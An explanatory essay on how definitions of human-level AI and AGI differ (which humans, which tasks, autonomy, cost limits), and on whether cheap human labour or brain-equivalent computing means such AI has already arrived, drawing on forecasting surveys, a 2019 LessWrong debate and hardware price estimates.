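# Has human-level AI already arrived? Arguments from the cost of labour, and the definitions used in forecasting

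## What "human-level" can mean

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly what a human mind can. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that is competent at most kinds of intellectual task. According to *agi (disambiguation)*, Jasmine Sun's history of the idea on jasmi.news, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised the term from 2002, partly to distinguish their goal from single-skill programs. Neither term has an agreed test, and estimates of when machines will reach either level differ by decades.

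In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Within days, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). But the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) had put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

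The 24-year gap is better explained by the two sides measuring different things than by the release of Astra. The panel worked from a written definition with numbers in it. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Brockman and Huang gave no definition, test or threshold. The experts answered in April and May, before Astra came out, so they had not seen quite the same evidence, but they knew the models that led up to it, and one release is unlikely to account for so large a gap.

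People who call a machine "human-level" make several choices about what the term means, usually without stating them. *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page that AI Impacts revised until 2022, lists many of these choices. Each one can change the date at which human-level AI counts as having arrived.

### Which person, and which work

The most obvious problem with "human-level" is which humans to compare AI with. As jasmi.news puts it, "Better than some humans, or all of them?" In his surveys of AI researchers, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a modest standard: a machine that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard is much higher. It requires AGI to outperform the professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. No living person could meet this standard, because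 a lawyer who is better than nine in ten lawyers is not also better than nine in ten accountants, translators and structural engineers. The comparison is therefore with a whole workforce of strong performers. OpenAI's Charter refers to systems that "outperform humans" without specifying which humans.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Hardly anyone requires the machine to look like a person. AI Impacts notes that people commonly mean economically valuable skills, and sometimes a much narrower set, such as the skills needed for AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute excludes physical work, while the forecasting site Metaculus includes robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the Metaculus definition is too strict, because a system that could do every remote job might fail for lack of a good robot body. It also argues that the definition is too loose,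 because a system that met it might still be unable to manage long projects or produce new scientific ideas.

Definitions also differ in whether they count jobs or tasks. Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, proposed an "employment test" that measures progress by the fraction of human jobs machines can perform acceptably. Other definitions count tasks, which can give a very different result. If every job consisted of ten tasks and a machine could do nine of them in each, it could do 90% of all tasks but no whole job. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, so such a machine could satisfy that part of it while every employer still needed a person for the tenth task. jasmi.news adds that most jobs are more than bundles of tasks, since they also require initiative, dealing with other people and adapting to change.

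People can disagree about what counts as doing even a single task. AI Impacts imagines an AI that replaces all hairdressers by giving a slightly worse haircut very cheaply. If that does not count as matching a hairdresser, AI could displace everybody without ever being human-level. If it does count, the line is hard to draw, because buyers already prefer the output of many machines to that of people, and nobody calls those machines human-level. A definition that requires total replacement is too strict, because a few diners will always want a human waiter, and it doesn't matter whether they change their minds.

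### How reliably, with how much help, and available to whom

Much of the evidence on what AI can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with each other or with people. A score is an average over many attempts, but a user may care more about the failures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In May 2026 it gave an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success, a figure that the Forecasting Research Institute cites. So the model fails about one time in five on tasks of that length. If a piece of work has five such stages, each must succeed, and failures are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Few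 people would keep an accountant who failed that often, but they might well keep an assistant whose drafts somebody else checks.

A test result also depends on the harness, the software that determines what tools and memory a model has during the test. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, under one harness and 99.9% under another. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the model was the same both times, and that the higher score came from a harness that let it keep its reasoning between moves. People also keep their memories during a test, which is an argument for using the higher score, but the harness behind the lower score gives every company's model the same conditions.

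Some definitions of human-level AI require autonomy as well as skill. Under OpenAI's Charter, an AGI must be "highly autonomous" and must also do better than people at most work that has economic value. Business Standard splits this into breadth across kinds of work and the ability to do the work without a person directing each step. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI do not require autonomy, according to jasmi.news.

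A mathematical result from November 2026 shows why the difference is awkward. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups that maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later. Alpöge wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end. Claude would get a great deal of credit under a definition that counts a machine's share of joint work. Applying a definition that requires unaided work would mean knowing what Claude could have done without him, which a successful collaboration does not show.

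The last choice is whether the machine must be on the market. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires it to be commercially available. The large surveys of AI researchers instead define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by what unaided machines can do, whether or not anyone adopts them. Their "full automation of labour" similarly requires only that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This difference matters in practice because an ability can exist without being for sale. Fried reported that OpenAI released Astra but restricted its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. A definition can also set a financial threshold. According to a report in The Information, relayed by jasmi.news, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as systems able to reach $100 billion in profits,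 which depend on customers and competitors as well as intelligence.

### At any cost, or at human cost

Most claims that human-level AI is already here are claims about price. The spending falls into two kinds, training and inference. Training produces a model and can be extremely expensive. OpenAI said that Astra's training run used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Inference means running the trained model, and its cost recurs with every use. Suppliers often charge for it by the token, the unit of text a model reads and writes, which is about three quarters of an English word. Comparisons with wages normally concern inference, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition mentions no other cost.

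AI Impacts distinguishes two meanings of "human-level" that people ordinarily conflate. "Human-level at any cost" describes AI that can match a person, however much it costs to run. "Human-level at human cost" describes AI that can do so for no more than the person would earn.

Three defensible definitions of human-level AI can give three different dates for the same system because they set different limits on cost. For example, an AI system might do everything an accountant does, equally well and at the same speed, for $2,000 an hour, while the accountant costs $60. The system is already human-level if cost is ignored, but it is not human-level at human cost, and no firm with an accountant available would use it. The Forecasting Research Institute's rule falls in between, allowing an inference cost of up to five times that of the equivalent human labour, or $300 an hour here. If the system's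 price halved every year, it would meet that rule after three years, at $250 an hour, and undercut the accountant after six, at about $31.

An hourly price can mislead, though, because machines and people work at different speeds. If the same system took ten hours to do what the accountant does in one, the work would cost $20,000 instead of $60. If it did a 40-hour week's work in one hour, it would cost $2,000, compared with $2,400 for the accountant. A better measure is the cost per accepted task, which is the full price of one usable result, including failed attempts and human checking. If an attempt costs $10, checking it costs $5, and four in five attempts succeed, each usable result costs $15 divided by 0.8, or $18.75, nearly twice the $10 price of an attempt.

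AI Impacts suggests the any-cost sense for questions about how people will react to a human-level machine, or whether it might acquire resources illicitly and cause destruction. A single very expensive system could be enough for either. The human-cost sense is the relevant one for replacing workers, very fast economic growth, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

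It is unclear how long the gap between the two would last. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, thought that the any-cost machine could plausibly come years before the affordable one, and that people treat the two events as one mainly because they lack separate words for them. AI Impacts observed that few existing applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which would suggest a short gap. But it did not rely on this, because an early system might be both far more expensive and far slower.

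### Why the first "human-level" machine would be superhuman

Grace also objects to the term because it tends to make people picture a machine evenly matched with a person. AI systems develop skills at different rates, so by the time one acquires the last human skill, it will be far better than people at the others. In her example, a human-level AI built in 2015 would have been much better than people at arithmetic from its first day. This is why she put "at least" in her title.

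If "human-level" means at least as good as people at every skill, its date is the year machines match people at the last remaining skill. Suppose machines match people at ten skills, one every two years from year 0 to year 18. They reach human level in year 18, by which time the first skill has had 18 years of further improvement. A definition that requires only nine of the ten skills is met in year 16. If the last skill instead takes until year 40, the date for all ten moves back by 22 years, while the date for nine stays the same. Also requiring machines to cost no more than people at each skill can delay either date but cannot bring it forward.

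The Riemann proof set off a public quarrel of this kind. Elon Musk took it to show that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that machines still could not drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice, and that no robot came close to an eight-year-old's physical skills. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the exchange, along with a reader's retort that driverless cars already carry paying customers. LeCun's examples are strong evidence against human-level AI if the definition includes physical skills, but have little bearing if it covers only non-physical work.

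A looser definition doesn't require a machine to match people at every task, and calls it human-level once it is competitive with a person overall, even if it is better at some things and worse at others. AI Impacts finds this too loose, because companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and by that standard a microscope might be superhuman. A machine can have the same market value as a worker without the traits that make people care about the question, such as agency or the tendency to put people out of work. AI Impacts also concedes that, under the stricter definition, the effects people predict for human-level AI may begin before any machine technically qualifies.

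### The positions in dispute

"Human-level AI is already here" can mean several things. One is that people are themselves general intelligences and cost less than a server farm. Another is that hardware as powerful as a brain already costs less than a person's wage, with computing power measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs per second. A third is that AI systems already do the work people do for less than people charge.

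Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023, without reference to price, that language models were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Their view depends on a distinction between how general a system is and how intelligent it is, which Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. In Musser's examples, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Forecasters mostly define human-level AI by jobs and tasks or by benchmark scores, and still ask when it will arrive.

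## The claim that general intelligence is already cheap because people have it

One version of the claim that human-level intelligence is already here refers to people rather than machines. In *Artificial general intelligence is here, and it's useless*, the pseudonymous George3d6 (2019) counted 7,714,576,923 general intelligences on Earth, his estimate of the human population. He posted the essay on 23 October 2019 on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about the dangers of AGI. He thought the worry was a myth, and most of the essay explains why he expected AGI to be of little use even if somebody built it.

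He first argued that employers could hire most people for less than $2 an hour, and that a person's living costs were between $5 and $50 a day, depending on where they lived. That was much less than the cost of a server farm used to train a complex machine-learning model. He added that people could learn new skills, share them with others and invent new tasks for themselves.

But he argued that nobody complains about a severe shortage of humans, and that few people asked how to improve the future would suggest a much higher birth rate. If 70 billion people would not be much better than 7 billion, he saw no reason to expect artificial brains to help. He said anyone who disagreed had to explain why wages for ordinary mental work were not soaring, and why hundreds of millions of people with average brains could not find jobs. On this view, a machine copy of an ordinary person would add to a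 supply of labour that is already partly unused.

A defender of AGI could reply that quality matters more than numbers, since a few dozen minds like the mathematician John von Neumann's might achieve what millions of ordinary ones could not. The rest of the essay answers this reply.

### Why he thought a superhuman mind would not help either

His first answer was that nobody can define intelligence beyond the human range. He thought IQ tests work fairly well for ordinary people but are poor at identifying exceptional ones. Most high achievers have high IQs, but many people with the highest IQs have achieved little. A test designed for machines would have the same fault, and developers would make it worse by building machines to score well on the test. A score of 500 would not show that a machine was superhuman, even if a score of 100 might show that it was intelligent.

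If no test will do, a machine has to be judged by what it achieves, and he saw three ways to do this. Developers can check it against past data, but only where the right answer is known. Doctors can find out whether a scan really showed cancer, but not how a patient who died would have responded to a different treatment. Developers can use a simulation instead, but at the time a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars could simulate one medium-sized gene for only a few nanoseconds. That leaves trials in the real world, which are slow and expensive. He doubted that anyone would pay for them when millions of candidate machines might have to be tried before one was extremely clever.

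Finally, he argued that intelligence isn't the main thing holding people back. Bronze Age smiths could not make steel because they lacked hot enough furnaces, iron mines and trade networks, which greater intelligence would not have supplied. Quantum mechanics might have arrived a few years later without the physicist Max Planck, who could not have discovered it at all if he had been born into a Neolithic tribe. A superintelligent machine would "most certainly" help people build better tools, he wrote, but the need for factories and materials would soon delay its work, as it does everyone's.

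He ended by advising any business that thought it needed AGI to hire some of the 3 billion people in South East Asia, a figure several times the region's real population. He said Amazon was already doing this for its voice assistant Alexa because people were somewhat cheaper than machine learning.

### What the essay claims about machines

Despite its title, the essay counts no artificial intelligences. One commenter made this objection, agreeing that a human is a general intelligence but saying that everyone already knew that. The expert surveys' definition of HLMI requires unaided machines, so human labour cannot satisfy it, however cheap. If people did count, AGI would have arrived with the first humans, and forecasters would need another term for the event they are trying to date.

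George3d6 did not claim that any machine had reached human level. In the comments he wrote that there was no guarantee AGI would ever happen, and that computers used far more power than the brain on language and image tasks. His Alexa example also counts against the idea that human-level AI was already cheap. If Amazon paid people because software would have cost more, software could not yet match people at that work for the same cost in 2019.

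The essay therefore cannot show that forecasts of human-level AI are out of date, though it could still show that they are pointless if a machine that matched people would make no difference.

### Training costs and running costs

The comparison between a person and a server farm mixes two kinds of cost. Food and rent sustain an existing person, so they correspond to the cost of inference. The cost of training corresponds to that of raising and educating a child.

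A developer pays to train a model once and can then run as many copies as it has hardware for, so the cost per hour of work falls as the copies do more work. Suppose training costs $100 million and each hour of the model's work costs $1 to run. If the model does only 1,000 hours of work, each hour costs $100,001. If its copies do 100 million hours, about what 50,000 full-time workers do in a year, each hour costs $2. Each replacement model needs its own training, so if a model is obsolete after a year, the developer has only that year to recover the cost. Even then, the cost per hour can't be calculated from the price of the server farm without knowing how many hours the copies work.

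The essay leaves out the equivalent cost for people, but its figures allow a rough estimate. At $5 to $50 a day, supporting a child for 20 years costs $36,500 to $365,000. Spread over a career of 80,000 working hours, that adds about $0.46 to $4.56 to the cost of each hour, excluding spending on schools. The upper figure is more than twice the $2 wage. Because people can't be copied, this cost recurs for each new worker.

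Employers rarely pay this cost, which falls on parents and governments, so there is a fair case for leaving it out. A firm deciding whom to hire cares only about the wage. But the same firm would not pay for the server farm either, only whatever the developer charged for using the model. The training bill matters to whoever is deciding whether to build the machine, yet the essay uses it to suggest that people are the better bargain for everyone.

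He also gave no source for the $2 hourly wage. Eight hours at that rate comes to $16, which would not support somebody whose upkeep costs $50 a day, so it is a price for labour in places where living costs are low. It is a poor guide to the cost of matching a strong professional, which is the standard in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI.

### Whether more minds would help

The post's score on LessWrong fell to −8, with 18 votes cast. Daniel Kokotajlo, since become well known for forecasting AI progress, answered it point by point in the comments. He attributed the downvotes to a failure to understand the positions the post criticised, and later added a note regretting his harsh tone.

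On the wage argument, Kokotajlo accepted that ten times as many brains would achieve less than ten times as much, but thought they would still achieve a good deal more. He did not see why this implied that the value of average mental work had to soar. He was right, because a wage reflects what one more worker would add, which can be small even when all workers together produce a great deal. If output grows with the square root of the number of minds, while land, machinery and everything else stay fixed, ten times as many minds would produce about 3.2 times as much, but the value of one extra worker would fall to about 32% of what it was. Low wages for ordinary minds are therefore compatible with a large benefit from adding more of them.

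In the same example, 70 billion people would have to share 3.2 times the original output, so each would get about 32% of the original amount on average. If machines did the additional work, the original 7 billion people would share all of that output, less the cost of running the machines. This is a good reason to want cheap artificial workers but not a tenfold increase in births.

Unemployment among people of average intelligence is weak evidence too. A person may be out of work because there are few employers nearby or because they have not been taught the right skills. A program can run on any suitable computer, and once one copy has learned a job, the others do not need to be taught it.

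Another commenter made this last point, saying that firms must recruit and train people but can copy software, and gave audio transcription as a job where this was already happening. George3d6 agreed in theory, but said that in practice companies were appearing in every field "from cabbage maturation detection to dog breed validation", each with staff struggling to get much the same code to work. That was a reasonable complaint about narrow systems that needed setting up separately for each job. It applies less to a general system, because a machine with a person's abilities could do much of the setup itself.

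### Speed, price, coordination and quality

Kokotajlo's main objection was that the essay treats an artificial mind as one more person. Machines might be much faster than people, much cheaper, much better at working in teams, or cleverer. He argued that the first three advantages would be enough to make AGI "world-shakingly powerful even if it was no smarter than me". A machine that thought like an ordinary office worker but ten times as fast would finish a year's work in a little over five weeks. No employer can get that speed from an ordinary worker at any wage, and hiring ten people does not always achieve it, because some steps cannot start until earlier ones are finished.

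This objection most weakens the first part of the essay. George3d6 replied that he had never meant that part to stand alone, only to serve as a premise for the claim that AGI might not happen or be useful. He compared it to pointing out that aircraft and satellites have found no gods in the sky, which proves nothing by itself but may make someone who is undecided think. Replying to someone else, he accepted that some objections counted against treating AI as equivalent to a human brain, but thought the essay's argument held without that equivalence. If so, the argument has to rest on the later steps about definitions, testing and tools.

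### Whether anyone could recognise a superhuman machine

Kokotajlo saw the argument about IQ as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. He called the extension to superintelligence "decent and novel", but thought the same reasoning would also support false conclusions. For example, before aeroplanes existed, someone could have argued that fast aircraft would not shorten an Atlantic crossing, because loading and stops also take time and so a vehicle's speed is only a rough guide to the length of the journey. He added that developers want systems with large effects in the world, and will keep and improve the ones that have them, whatever they score on a test.

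Another commenter offered AIXI as a definition of intelligence that does not depend on people. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly. George3d6 replied that a definition nobody can use to build an intelligent agent isn't really a definition. That seems too strict, because people can define a perfect circle without being able to draw one. But an investor can't use AIXI to tell which of two real machines is more intelligent, so it doesn't solve George3d6's problem about testing.

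Forecasters mostly avoid the problem by asking what work a machine can do, which requires no general theory of intelligence. In some fields, checking an exceptional result is also much easier than producing it. A mathematician can check a proof line by line without knowing how intelligent its author was. But testing a new cancer treatment still takes patients, money and years, as the essay said.

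Kokotajlo's response to those costs was "So what?" He argued that existing machine-learning systems also had to be tested in the world, and this had hardly slowed their progress. He added that if superhuman machines were hard to test, people would probably release them untested, which was a reason to worry more. The author answered that a test meant only giving a machine a small amount of physical resources and watching what it does with them. Even this would be slow and expensive, because real life cannot be sped up. That is a good reason to expect delays, but it does not make the machine useless after testing.

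### Whether tools are the real limit

Kokotajlo accepted that a superintelligent machine would eventually run into physical limits, such as the speed of factory robots or of DNA synthesis, but he thought there was a lot of room for improvement before then. How much room depends on how much physical work and experimentation better thinking can replace. If a research project takes four months of thinking and eight months of building equipment and running experiments, a machine that thinks ten times as fast cuts the total from 12 months to 8.4. If better thinking also lets the team skip half of the building and experiments, the total falls to 4.4 months.

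Several of the essay's historical examples support its argument less than they first appear to. If someone else would soon have made Planck's discovery, it is because other capable physicists were working on related problems, which suggests that having many minds is useful. The commenter who proposed AIXI also argued that technology is more technique than tools, and described a video of someone making an electric battery with only Stone Age tools and foraged materials. Those materials had been available for thousands of years before anyone knew what to do with them. Steel is a better example for the essay, because a Bronze Age smith who knew the recipe would still have lacked the mines and the furnace.

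Kokotajlo's most general complaint was that the same arguments could show that machine learning would bring no great progress, a conclusion the essay explicitly rejects. The author conceded that he could be read that way. He said he expected AI to produce a significant amount of progress, *x*, while believers in AGI expected 100 million times *x*. This position is much milder than the title's "useless", and it makes the dispute one about the size of the effect, which neither of them tried to estimate.

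### What remains of the argument

The essay is right that a machine that only matches people, and costs more than they do, would change little. In the square-root example, firms would add machines until the value of one more hour of work fell to the cost of an hour of machine work. If a machine cost as much as a worker, they would add none. At 90% of the wage, they would add enough to raise output by about 11%, and at half the wage, enough to double it. The size of the change depends on how far the price falls below the wage, and reaching human level only makes that comparison possible.

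This argument is a problem for definitions of AGI that allow a high cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition allows a system to cost up to five times as much as human labour. A system at that limit could count as AGI while employers kept hiring people, except where it worked much faster or there was nobody suitable to hire.

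## The claim that computing as powerful as a brain already costs less than a wage

George3d6 compared a person's upkeep with the price of a server farm, but he did not ask how large the server farm must be to match one person. Other researchers have tried to answer this by estimating how much computing the brain does. Anyone can then compare the cost of equivalent hardware with a wage.

The strongest version of the argument is that the brain is a physical system that processes information, so a powerful enough computer could do the same work. On this view, if such a computer rents for less than a person earns, only the software for human-level AI is missing, and software costs almost nothing to copy once it exists.

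The calculation has two inputs:

hourly price = computing power of a brain in FLOP/s × price of one FLOP/s for an hour

The price of hardware is fairly easy to find, but published estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of hundreds of billions.

### What a brain's worth of computing cost in 2015

One of the lowest estimates of the computing needed to match a brain comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec 1998) starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it better than most of the brain. Moravec estimated that it detects a million edges and movements ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as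 large, which gives 100 trillion. The result depends a good deal on the method of scaling up. An earlier attempt, which Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, started from the same billion but scaled by the number of neurons, and came to only 10 trillion.

Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, converted Moravec's 100 trillion instructions into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. She put the price of one FLOP/s for an hour at about $10⁻¹³, so a brain's worth of computing cost about $3 an hour. She then did the same for an estimate by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and three by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The last column assumes, as she did, that prices fall tenfold every four years.

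| Estimate | FLOP/s | Price per hour in 2015 | Year the price reaches $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemical detail | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

Sandberg and Bostrom's figures are so high because they estimate the computing needed to emulate a brain, which means reproducing its internal workings. Their lowest figure covers the signals between neurons, and the highest includes much of the brain's chemistry. A machine might do an accountant's work without copying any of this, so $1 trillion an hour is the cost of one very laborious way to achieve human-level AI.

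Grace said that if Moravec's estimate and her prices were right, and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". There was no robot revolution in 2015, so at least one of those assumptions was wrong.

### How cheap the hardware has to be

Moravec expected suitable computers in the 2020s, but Grace's table gives 2009 as the year when the computing power he estimated became affordable. Moravec and Grace differed mainly over what counts as affordable. The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and were within a factor of 100 of Moravec's target for computing power. He thought nobody would use one to develop a single artificial person when millions of real people were available cheaply, which is close to George3d6's argument. Moravec thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost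 about $1,000.

Grace found this threshold hard to understand. A $1,000 machine that works 40 hours a week for three years costs about $0.16 an hour, far less than almost anybody earns. She expected someone to build human-level AI by the time the price of the hardware fell to about $1 million, since a computer that does $50 worth of work an hour for three years should be worth about that much.

Grace's two hourly figures assume different working weeks. At $50 an hour, a machine has to run continuously for three years to earn about $1.3 million. On a 40-hour week over the same period, a $1 million machine costs $160 an hour, which is more than most professionals earn. It is reasonable to assume that a computer runs continuously, but Moravec's $1,000 machine would then cost only $0.04 an hour. Grace's threshold is therefore closer to the point at which an employer would start to save money.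 Using $1,000 instead of $1 million delays the date by 12 years if prices fall tenfold every four years.

AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), last updated in 2020, used a higher threshold of $100 an hour, or about $2.6 million for hardware that runs for three years. It estimated the brain's computing power at between 10¹⁶ and 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, based on how quickly brains and computers move information internally. Matching the brain at that price would therefore require 4 billion to 130 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 offered between 0.3 billion and 30 billion, so the ranges overlapped.

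After also trying a wider set of brain estimates, AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would come later. It said it was not confident in any of these figures. It also found that hardware prices had recently been falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. At that rate, the 2027 date in Grace's table would move to between 2045 and 2063.

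### The same calculation in 2026

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a more thorough estimate of the brain's computing power in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The method he trusted most counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other, and each carries roughly 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

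Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He thought there was a less than 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

Moravec's figure falls inside the range, but Carlsmith doubted the method behind it. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), a summary of the work, he pointed out that the retina does more than detect edges and movement, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's estimate of a billion. Scaling those figures up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith gave this result little weight because such networks may use far more computing than the task requires.

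An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in AI work, which is the amount Carlsmith thought was probably enough. GPUPriceBook listed the cheapest rental in June 2026 at $1.93 an hour. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated) lists Amazon's October price as $5.97 an hour for capacity paid for in advance. At the expensive end, Laurent's *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (2026) lists Google's price for eight H100s as $88.49 an hour, or $11.06 each.

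A brain's worth of computing at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s therefore costs between $1.93 and $11.06 an hour. At 10¹³ it needs a hundredth of a chip and costs between 2 and 11 cents. At 10¹⁷ it needs 100 chips and costs between $193 and $1,106. If the true figure were 10²¹, the computing would cost at least $1.9 million an hour.

The claim about price is probably true for professional wages in rich countries. The cheapest rental even costs a few cents less than the $2 an hour for which George3d6 thought employers could hire most people. But computing power at the upper end of Carlsmith's main range would cost more than all but the best-paid workers earn.

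These figures hold only if the chip always runs at full speed. If the software used 40% of its capacity, Amazon's $5.97 an hour would become about $15. Memory could raise the cost much more. Moravec estimated that the brain stores about 100 million megabytes, at one byte per synapse. A standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing that much would take 1,250 chips, at a cost of about $7,460 an hour. If 1,250 copies of the same artificial mind could share those stored connections, the cost would fall back to $5.97 an hour for each copy, but an employer who wanted only one copy would still have to pay for all the chips. Carlsmith assumed that memory would be adequate, and warned that his estimates could not show which actual computers would match a brain.

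At Grace's 2015 price, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost $100 an hour, about 17 times what Amazon charged in 2026. If prices had fallen tenfold every four years, the cost would now be about 13 cents an hour. The comparison is rough, because rental prices include the provider's profit and newer chips gain some of their speed by doing less precise arithmetic. But it fits the slowdown that AI Impacts found.

Rents have even risen recently. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median price for a group of chips including the H100 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that almost no GPUs were available early in the year. Success in AI could also keep computing expensive. If software let a chip that rents for $6 an hour do $60 of work in that time, firms would compete for chips and push up the rent until manufacturers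 caught up with demand.

### Whether cheap hardware is enough

Moravec treated hardware as the main obstacle because he thought AI performance had kept pace with the power of the computers researchers could use. Robots with 1 million instructions a second could follow a white line, and those with 100 million could follow a road. Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 trillion, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measure of that fraction, so Deep Blue's win is weak support for his estimate of the brain's computing power.

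More computing clearly helped with all of these tasks, but that does not mean a program for any task will appear soon after the hardware becomes affordable. Grace described two extremes. The brain might use simple methods, in which case human-level AI would follow almost as soon as somebody had enough hardware, or it might depend on unknown methods that no realistic amount of hardware could replace. She expected the truth to be somewhere in between.

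If affordable hardware exists for years without human-level AI, that is evidence against the hardware-only view. The evidence is stronger the more confident people are that the hardware is good enough. Suppose someone in 2017 gave a 50% chance to the view that human-level AI appears as soon as the hardware is affordable, and was sure that if this view was false, human-level AI would not have appeared yet. If they accepted AI Impacts' 30% chance that the hardware existed, the absence of human-level AI should have lowered their confidence in the view to 41%. If they were 90% sure that the hardware existed, it should have fallen to 9%. In both cases they should also have become less sure that the hardware existed, since the brain may do more computing than they thought.

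Carlsmith's figures make the evidence for this claim fairly strong. In 2020, a V100, an earlier Nvidia chip, cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Ten of them could perform up to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and their price spread over three years of continuous use comes to about $3.80 an hour, before electricity. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, the hardware already cost less per hour in 2020 than most professionals earned. GPT-3, the leading language model that year, could not have replaced those professionals.

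Human-level AI could also arrive before hardware equals the brain, as AI Impacts noted, if the software used its hardware more efficiently than the brain does. Carlsmith compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to cross the river, although a better design might need far fewer. Human-level AI needs some minimum amount of computing, and nobody knows how far below the brain's that minimum is.

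### From running a brain to training one

The hourly prices above cover running the software but not training it. Carlsmith gave the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. In 1998, Moravec envisioned powerful computers at a factory doing the training and ordinary robots running copies of the result.

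Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his work in a 2020 forecast based on "biological anchors". These are guesses from biology about how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI system. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes six. One is all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved. Another is the computation one human brain does between birth and age 32. Three more start from the brain's processing power and use the observed relationship between a neural network's size and the training it needs.

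Training could add greatly to the cost. The lifetime anchor estimates the computation needed for training, starting from 32 years of brain activity, which comes to about 10²⁴ operations at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. An H100 at full speed would take about 280,000 hours to do them, which would cost about $1.7 million at Amazon's price. But a machine may learn much less efficiently than a child. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, Cotra's median for this anchor was about 10²⁸ operations, which would cost about $17 billion on the same chips. She gave the anchor 5% of the weight in her forecast.

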